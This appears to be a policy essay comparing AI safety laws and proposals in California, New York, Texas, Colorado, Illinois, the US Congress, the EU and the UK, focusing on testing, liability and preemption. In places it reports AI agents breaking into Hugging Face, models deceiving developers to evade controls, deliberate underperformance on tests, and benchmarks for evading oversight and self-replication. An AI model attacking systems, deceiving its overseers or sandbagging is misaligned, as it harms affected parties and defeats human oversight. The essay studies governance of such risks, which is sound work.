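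OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attack shows what SB 53 can miss. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Short of a mass disaster or damage above $1 billion, OpenAI would otherwise have had to report the attack only if a model had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack would have fitted SB 1047's definition of an incident more easily, because that included a model acting on its own without a user's request, provided that this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. California still had legal tools besides SB 53, and it sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

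The whistleblower section has a similar gap. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or particular people inside the company, but not those who report one to an evaluator such as METR. It would therefore not have protected Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, for his conversations with METR.

SB 53 also allows a company to weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would not prevent a revision like Anthropic's of February 2026, which loosened the company's promise to stop.

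### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar path with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required a safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to cut those limits to $1 million and $3 million. The 72-hour deadline remained, so developers will have to report incidents sooner in New York than in California.

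In both states, the requirements to publish a framework and report incidents became law, but the penalties fell by 90% between the draft and the final law. Opponents seem to have cared more about the size of the penalties than about having to publish.

### Did frameworks replace audits and liability?

Publishing a framework may have become an accepted substitute for audits and liability. Alternatively, industry opposition may have removed audits and liability regardless, and SB 53 added the requirements that could still pass.

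Some of the evidence supports the view that published frameworks displaced liability and audits. The legislature wrote into SB 53 that developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, and it made those frameworks the basis of the law. In its letter, Anthropic praised disclosure as the better alternative to mandates. A company that already publishes a framework can accept a law requiring one without changing much, and legislators can then say they have regulated frontier AI.

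Both SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53 combined a published framework with an audit, and legislators expected the auditor to check the framework. Neither the veto message nor the committee's analyses argue that publishing a framework makes an audit unnecessary, and the July analysis argues that an audit is still needed.

California legislators clearly gave serious consideration to audits and the duty of care. Both houses passed SB 1047, which included both, and a committee amendment brought audits back the next year. There is much weaker evidence that decision-makers dropped these measures because they had frameworks. The governor gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and the committee attributed the later cuts to opposition.

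The duty of care would probably have failed anyway, since it was lost in the veto and Wiener did not restore it. Saying the same of audits would overstate the case, because they were not due until 2030 and had won a unanimous committee vote.

Still, the shortage of qualified auditors was also raised as an objection to three other California bills on AI auditing, so the objection did not depend on frameworks. The framework requirement left in the bill may have made the audits easier to give up, because legislators could drop them and still pass a law. Without that requirement, though, California would more likely have passed no law in 2025, and so would have had no mandatory incident reports either.

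## Laws and bills that reward testing with legal protection

Under some laws and bills, a company that tests its system, obtains a certificate or publishes a safety report gets some protection from lawsuits, penalties or state regulation. California's legislators never wrote down a bargain like this, in which published frameworks would replace audits and liability. If testing displaces other checks by law, the evidence should be in the texts that do contain such a bargain.

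### Four forms of protection

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot before release, but the chatbot later gives someone dangerous advice, and the injured person sues for carelessness. How much the testing helps the developer in court depends on which form of protection the legislature chose.

| Form | Effect on the lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the developer was careful unless the injured person proves otherwise |
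| Affirmative defense | The developer wins if it proves that it did what the statute describes, even if the claim is otherwise good |
| Safe harbor | The developer gets protection for following a stated practice; the legislature can write this as a presumption, a defense or outright immunity |
| Preemption | The claim fails if federal law overrides the state rule behind it, however careless the developer was |

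These forms also differ in how much the public learns. A developer that relies on an affirmative defense has to produce its tests, and the other side can question them. Preemption is mostly a question of law, so a judge can often dismiss the case before the developer hands over any documents.

### Red-teaming defenses in Texas and Colorado

Texas has had a legal defense based on red-teaming since January 1, 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" any of four means. One is "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing." The others are feedback from other people, following state agencies' guidelines, and an internal review by a defendant that substantially complies with a recognized risk-management framework.

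Read literally, the defense is very generous because it doesn't require the company to fix what it found. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time, so the cases that reach court will mostly involve violations the company did not or could not cure. A company that found such a violation by red teaming could still claim the defense, although a judge might well refuse to read the statute that way.

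The defense has little practical use because most of the law's prohibitions apply only to people who intend the harm, such as someone who builds a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A company already knows what it intends without red teaming. The law also contains a "rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care as required under this chapter," but no other section of the chapter requires reasonable care. The presumption may be left over from an earlier bill by the same sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, which would have imposed a duty of care and required impact assessments for high-risk systems.

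The defense also applies only in "an action under this section," meaning a suit by the attorney general for penalties or an injunction. Private individuals cannot sue under the law, so the defense takes no claim away from them. The law does take power away from Texas cities, because it overrides any local rule on the use of AI. Houston, for example, could not require a bias audit like New York City's. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* calls the law "something of a middle path" because it regulates a short list of harmful uses and does not regulate how powerful models can be.

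Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a stricter version of the defense. To use it, a company had to find the violation through red teaming, user feedback or internal review and then cure it, and it had to be following a recognized risk-management framework. The Act also required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and annual impact assessments, so red teaming did not excuse a company from assessing its system's effects.

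None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, which will apply from January 1, 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law covers automated tools used for "consequential decisions" about people. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what the legislature removed, including the duty of care, the impact assessments and the affirmative defenses. Complying with the new law is no defense to claims under other laws, as Morrison Foerster (2026) notes.

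The repeal had little to do with testing. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in Europe's decision to delay its own AI Act. The AI company xAI had sued to block the Colorado law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, LawFuel reports. But the governor's working group had already published its replacement in mid-March, and legislators adopted it almost word for word, so the federal intervention can at most have sped up their decision.

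### Protection for certificates and published reports

California's SB 813 would have given AI developers protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage if private bodies approved by the attorney general certified their models. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025 with support from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private oversight of AI. Certification would have been voluntary, with legal protection as the incentive. The bill would have brought outside scrutiny to companies that no law then required to accept any, but it would also have made it harder for injured people to win lawsuits. It did not pass that year.

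The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, offered developers more legal protection in exchange for fewer requirements. It provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report. A critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through certain weapons or through a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

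Victims of the largest disasters would have lost the ordinary claim for negligence, but someone hurt in a small accident could still have sued a careless developer.

The conditions were also easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and the developer could redact it to protect trade secrets. The bill set no standard for how good the safeguards had to be. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill didn't require the model to do well in that evaluation, though releasing it after an alarming result might have counted as reckless.

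OpenAI backed SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which combined published safety plans with incident reporting and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Experts told the magazine that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026).

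### Federal testing in exchange for state law

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, which would add federal oversight in exchange for limits on state regulation. The largest developers would have to hire "independent verification organizations", licensed by a federal official, to audit them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). States would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models, though not their use, for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that this would apply to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

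In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the research institute LawAI calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so much state law. The sponsors introduced a version of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, offers a similar exchange on different terms. The company had been circulating it to congressional offices. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes an unfinished 37-page text with an empty findings section and several amounts left blank. Its main terms are:

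- Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. The developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.
- Developers would have to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents within days.
- The Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, at first for 45 days. It would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes.
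- States could no longer set their own rules for developers on safety disclosure, incident reporting or outside evaluation. They would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and companies' use of AI.

On paper, the draft would replace much of what the states would lose with federal equivalents. It would also require outside evaluations, which California's SB 53 does not. The draft's weakness is in who does the evaluating. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price.

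Stopping a model might also become harder. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the court would not also be required to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. State courts and legislatures would lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape control better than the FRONTIER Act's.

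Anthropic has defended the exchange while conceding some of the criticism. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino wrote that a federal law replacing state rules should be "generally stronger and broader" than what states could achieve. He added that the draft preserves state common law on liability, the judge-made rules under which people sue for negligence. Mowshowitz replied that this was not a very strong federal standard and that the government needs to be able to withdraw a model first and argue about it afterward.

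The Senate's version would add a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it in September. The government could block a model, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the bill would also override state AI laws. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, attributed the design requirement to two Senate aides. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

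This could establish nationwide the duty that California lost when its governor vetoed SB 1047. Its effect would depend largely on who could enforce it, and the negotiators had published no text. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29, the day President Trump and AI companies signed a voluntary accord.

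### Whether the exchange is worth making

A company that looks hard for flaws in its system creates evidence against itself. If its red team finds a danger and the company releases the system anyway, an injured person's lawyer will ask for the red team's report. New York City employers faced the same problem with bias audits, and some paid for an audit and then kept it private. A defense like Colorado's reduces the legal risk of testing, but it protects only companies that fix the flaws they find.

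Legal protection can also make a company's duties more predictable. After a harm, juries decide what "reasonable care" required, and juries in different states may disagree. A developer that knows which tests qualify for protection can plan for them. This predictability helps small companies most, because they can't afford a long lawsuit even if they win. But the Illinois and federal measures are aimed at the largest developers.

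The trouble is that protection tied to a test removes much of the reason to do more than the test requires. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and an extra $10 million of testing would lead to fixes that halve the chance. The extra testing reduces expected damage by 0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million. A developer that would have to pay for the damage should therefore spend the money. A developer that has already earned immunity by publishing a protocol saves nothing in damages by spending it. (Liability is an imperfect incentive here too, since few companies could pay $50 billion.)

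This matters more in AI than in most industries because the tests go out of date quickly. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could raise the standard for evaluators, and states could not fill the gap in the meantime. A legislature can reduce this problem by letting a regulator update the test or making the protection expire, as the June House draft did with its three-year limit.

Legal protection can also keep a company's internal documents out of court. The Illinois bill would still have allowed claims for recklessness, but a plaintiff would probably have needed some evidence of recklessness before obtaining the documents that might prove it.

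### Medical devices and drugs

American medical law has given legal protection in return for testing for one kind of product but not for another. Charles Riegel was seriously injured in 1996 when a balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst in his artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review for devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that he and his wife could not sue under state law over the device's design or label. A 1976 statute barred states from imposing safety requirements on devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the court held that a successful lawsuit would impose such a requirement.

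A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court reached the opposite result for drugs. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The agency had approved the drug and its label. The court upheld the verdict in her favor, six to three, because Congress had written no comparable clause for prescription drugs and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for permission. The majority also said that such lawsuits reveal unknown hazards and encourage manufacturers to disclose risks promptly.

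The court had reached a different result in an earlier case, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), mainly because of what Congress had written, though the depth of the review mattered too. In that case, it refused to bar claims over a device that had gone through a lighter review, which took about 20 hours and in which the agency mainly checked whether the device resembled one already on sale. Premarket approval took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device.

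Cimino cited federal rules for high-risk medical devices as a precedent for Anthropic's approach. The comparison is awkward because those rules ended many injured people's claims, and Anthropic says its draft would not. The Illinois bill is closer to *Riegel* in the claims it would have ended, but it would not have required anything like 1,200 hours of review, because no agency would have had to approve the developer's protocol.

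Even a clause that preserves lawsuits does not always protect them. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a separate Senate bill that would leave in place any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law." The federal car safety statute had a clause preserving common-law liability, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court still barred a claim over a missing airbag because the claim conflicted with a federal regulation that gave carmakers a choice of safety equipment.

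### Testing as the price of preemption

The accountability mechanisms at stake were realistic options. Colorado had enacted a duty of care and impact assessments, people in Illinois can already sue for negligence, and California and New York have frontier AI laws. Liability also has supporters in Congress, where a House Democrat floated a draft in October that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

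So far, though, testing has not displaced other accountability mechanisms in these states. Colorado's legislators repealed the red-teaming defense along with the law's other provisions, so testing did not replace them. Texas never enacted the duty of care and impact assessments in Capriglione's earlier bill, and its red-teaming defense is too narrow to replace them. The Illinois bill, the clearest attempt to replace liability with a published safety protocol, stalled.

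Preemption is different, because its supporters openly present federal testing as what the public gets in return. They also had other reasons to want preemption, and many would evidently accept it without the testing. In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development. It proposed no compulsory testing in exchange, only that security agencies should have the expertise to understand frontier models.

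Supporters of preemption may not be able to get it without the tests. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a moratorium on state AI laws that came with no federal safety standard. A year later, preemption paired with compulsory audits had sponsors from both parties in the House. The politics of AI changed a great deal in between, and Congress may still pass nothing, but the comparison suggests that a testing requirement makes it easier to vote for overriding state law. If the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill passes, the states' loss of authority would be the clearest case yet of a test helping to displace other checks, although opponents of those checks wanted them gone before anyone offered a test.

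## Testing backed by law in the European Union and without it in the United Kingdom

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The US Congress has not made such testing compulsory. The British government also favors evaluation and has one of the best-funded state teams of model testers, but no British law requires a company to hand over a model or act on the results. If testing tends to displace other checks, comparing the EU and the UK may show whether legal force lessens or worsens that effect.

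### What Article 55 requires

The duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk," which roughly means that a failure or misuse could do serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, a provider must:

- evaluate the model by standardized methods "reflecting the state of the art," including adversarial testing, and document the adversarial tests;
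- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules; and
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

In the EU AI Act, legislators adopted testing together with incident reporting and a duty to reduce risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a government neglects all other accountability mechanisms once it adopts a test. However, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the Act legally requires evaluation without defining it technically, leaving providers to work out what it involves.

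A code of practice fills much of that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, but it still has to meet Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so. A company that follows the code has a good argument that it complies, but the Commission can still disagree. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, notes that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity."

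### How the Code of Practice turns the duty into steps

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market:

1. The company identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always include four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
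2. It analyzes each risk. Evaluation is one part of this. The company must also gather information from beyond the model, such as records of past incidents, work out how harm could come about, and estimate its likelihood and severity.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using measurable tiers that it has defined itself and a safety margin.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It may not release the model until the risks are acceptable.

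This closely resembles the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already written, and the company still sets the threshold and judges the result. But it now has to explain itself to a regulator. The AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, both unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see some of what the testers saw. METR, by contrast, could publish only a minority of the evidence it found most useful at Anthropic.

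The Code also addresses some weaknesses of testing that Barnett and Thiergart described. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. They also need enough time, and the Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Nobody has to approve the model before release, though. A company can send the AI Office its report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version and the office thinks it is acting in good faith. The office can intervene afterward.

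The Code also includes some of the protections that California's working group wanted for outside researchers. After release, companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

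The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A serious cybersecurity breach must be reported even if nobody dies. The attack on Hugging Face, which mostly fell outside SB 53, fits the five-day category fairly well.

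### When a company can do without an outside evaluator

The Decoder reported that the first draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by testers such as the AI Office and suitable third parties. The final version still requires outside evaluators but allows two exemptions.

A company does not need an outside evaluator if it looked early for a qualified one and couldn't find any. A public call open for 20 business days is a sufficient search. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption could matter a good deal, because the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, wrote in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few organizations can do this work rigorously and securely. The exemption also gives companies little reason to help more evaluators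 get started.

The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no other known difference that would raise the risk.

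This is a sensible way to save scarce evaluators from retesting a smaller version of a familiar model. Its weakness is that the earlier model can qualify as a safe reference if it was on the market before the Code came out, the company knows it well, and the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In that case, neither model need have had an outside evaluation. The company has to justify either exemption to the AI Office, so the check depends largely on how closely officials read the reports.

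### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and restrict market access. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers meet Bovens's last condition, the possibility of consequences, which no private evaluator can supply.

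The Commission has few people for this work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In the Omnibus, legislators told the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but they also gave the office more AI systems to supervise.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. On September 11, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order." He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. By mid-October,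 Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was treating such incidents as the first real test of the rules. So far the Commission has asked questions and issued warnings, and it is too early to tell whether the office will punish a large American company.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. 高 (2026) reports his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If he is right, the duty to report incidents did not work as intended in the most prominent case so far. That case came a few weeks before the Commission could enforce the duty. The Commission has since opened channels for public complaints and for whistleblowers, so it will not have to rely entirely on companies to report on themselves.

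### What 194,955 benchmark questions leave out

A legal duty to test does little good if the tests don't cover the danger. In August 2026, Caban wrote in *Measurement Without Validity* that the abilities central to a loss of control "receive zero coverage across the entire public benchmark corpus." These abilities are evading human oversight, self-replication and automated AI research. The claim rests on an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, but that analysis supports only a narrower claim.

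In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) chose five of the benchmarks that five large developers most often cited in public and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort every question by which of the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code the question tested. Experts also sorted a sample of 597 questions, and the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

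| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber abilities | 31 |
| Knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The zeros are believable and to be expected from these six benchmarks. The largest, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as European history, which can't show whether a model would copy itself to another server. MMLU supplies 115,700 of the questions, a figure that matches the full dataset, including about 100,000 questions meant for training rather than testing. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, and their corpus doesn't include a biosecurity test that two of the developers had cited.

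Some of the other figures look doubtful. Gemini classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use abilities harmfully, although that benchmark consists of difficult academic questions. Any wrong answer to a factual question could count as making things up, which explains much of the first row.

The finding therefore applies to six well-known benchmarks, not to all public ones. The British institute, for example, had published a set of tests for self-replication in April 2025, four months before the analysis. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and that companies commission confidential tests from groups like METR, but Caban omits this qualification.

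The analysis still matters for the law because, under Article 55 alone, a company could run a hundred thousand questions, report excellent scores and say it had evaluated its model without testing for the risks that worried legislators most. The Code largely closes this gap by naming loss of control as a risk that every signatory must assess and by also requiring open-ended testing. A legal duty to test therefore has to specify the risks, since a test with many questions can still miss them.

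The gap remains in the exemption for similarly safe models, which depends partly on benchmark scores. Two models with the same MMLU score may differ greatly in their ability to evade oversight. The Code specifies "relevant" benchmarks, so the AI Office could refuse the exemption if a company uses general ones. Even a relevant score needs some interpretation, since many evaluations report performance without connecting it to loss of control, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out.

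### The liability law that was withdrawn and the one that survived

While the Code was being drafted, the EU dropped a proposed liability law. The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue when someone's fault led an AI system to harm them. Such claims are hard to prove because the evidence is usually inside the company and the system's reasoning may be obscure. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output.

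The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Its official reason was "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states, and it left open whether to try another approach. The announcement came as the Commission was promising business fewer and simpler rules, and a day after US vice president JD Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected strongly. But a colleague leading another committee's work on it had already called the directive premature and unnecessary, partly because the EU had just updated its law on defective products.

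That update, the revised Product Liability Directive, is due to apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult.

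In the EU, testing does not protect a manufacturer from these claims, which is the opposite of what the Illinois bill proposed. A manufacturer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, so a test of its own that found nothing is not enough. An evaluation written for the AI Office might help a plaintiff who obtains it.

The surviving directive, however, covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination. A job applicant rejected by biased software can still bring a claim under discrimination law, but without the help in obtaining evidence that the withdrawn directive would have given.

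### The delay to high-risk duties

The same person also has to wait for the AI Act's main protections. The Act classifies certain uses as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Public bodies and some companies must assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it.

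These duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2, 2027 for such uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. On its face, this fits Chen's claim, because model testing went ahead while impact assessment was delayed.

The legislators gave a different explanation. They said that the technical standards telling companies how to comply and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late, and they expected that going ahead would greatly increase costs. The European Commission had reported the same problems when it proposed the delay in 2025. There is independent evidence that the authorities were late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the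 Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing.

Testing did not obviously take staff or money from this work. European standards bodies write the standards, and member states set up and pay for their own authorities, while the AI Office handles the models. The model rules were ready sooner largely because they needed one code and one enforcer. If legislators had left evaluation out of the Act, the standards for hiring software would still have been late.

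The law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems meant to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such images. The focus on catastrophic risks in model testing has therefore not stopped European legislators from acting on other risks.

### The British institute

The British government started to build a testing team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give it early or priority access to their models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the international AI safety summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park.

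In a speech the week before, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate," because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would instead build the ability to evaluate models. Of the leaders discussed so far, Sunak said most plainly that testing should take the place of law, at least for a time. His government later accepted that countries would need binding rules once they understood the risks better.

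Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not let the institute test their models before release. Access improved later that year, when the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models.

The institute has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or punish a company. Almost every evaluation body in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* has the same weakness. The institute said early on that it is not a regulator and does not aim to declare any system safe. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, which is large for a research team but less than the £100 million or more that the Ada Lovelace Institute estimated for established safety regulators.

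Testing without legal powers has still done some good. The institute reported in 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. It also reported that its experts took about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with another model released six months later. Companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, though they are free to ignore them.

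In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks with security implications. Dropping bias was a political choice, made while the Trump administration was attacking work on bias in AI. It resembles the narrowing of risk that critics of testing describe, but the limits of testing can't explain it, because bias is one of the easiest things to test for. Benchmarks include tens of thousands of questions on it.

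### The bill that ministers kept postponing

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." The King's Speech later that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim more cautiously and did not name a bill. In November, Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

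He did not meet that target. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Publicly, the government said it was still refining its proposals to keep up with a fast-changing technology. By June, Kyle wanted a more comprehensive bill, covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. Liz Kendall replaced him in September, and by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill.

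In 2025, Parliament did ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which the manifesto had also promised. The law applies to people who misuse AI and places no new duty on the companies that develop frontier models.

### Was evaluation to blame?

Both mechanisms were realistic options in the EU. The AI Liability Directive had been formally proposed, though neither the Parliament nor the member states had agreed on a position, and the high-risk duties were already law. Nothing in the official reasons suggests that decision-makers gave up either because they had model evaluations. The argument that the liability proposal was unnecessary did play a part, but its opponents mainly saw another liability law as the substitute. The proposal had also been stuck for more than two years when the Commission gave up on it, and the Code was still a draft at that point. Both losses would very probably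 have happened without Article 55.

The British case is less clear. Sunak did treat evaluation as a reason not to legislate, but a binding law was already unlikely in 2023 because his government had decided against new AI legislation that March, before it set up the taskforce. When a law became a serious possibility under Labour, ministers gave other reasons for delaying it. The bill would also have strengthened testing, so Britain mainly lacked the power to enforce it.

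The institute may have made the delay easier to defend, since ministers could point to a respected body already examining the models. It may also have given ministers a reason for caution, because the institute depended on companies' goodwill and could lose it if the government antagonized them. The public record doesn't show that either effect was decisive. Fear of driving away investment and a wish to stay close to Washington would probably have delayed the bill even if Britain had never tested a model.

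## Voluntary federal testing and outside audits in the United States in 2026

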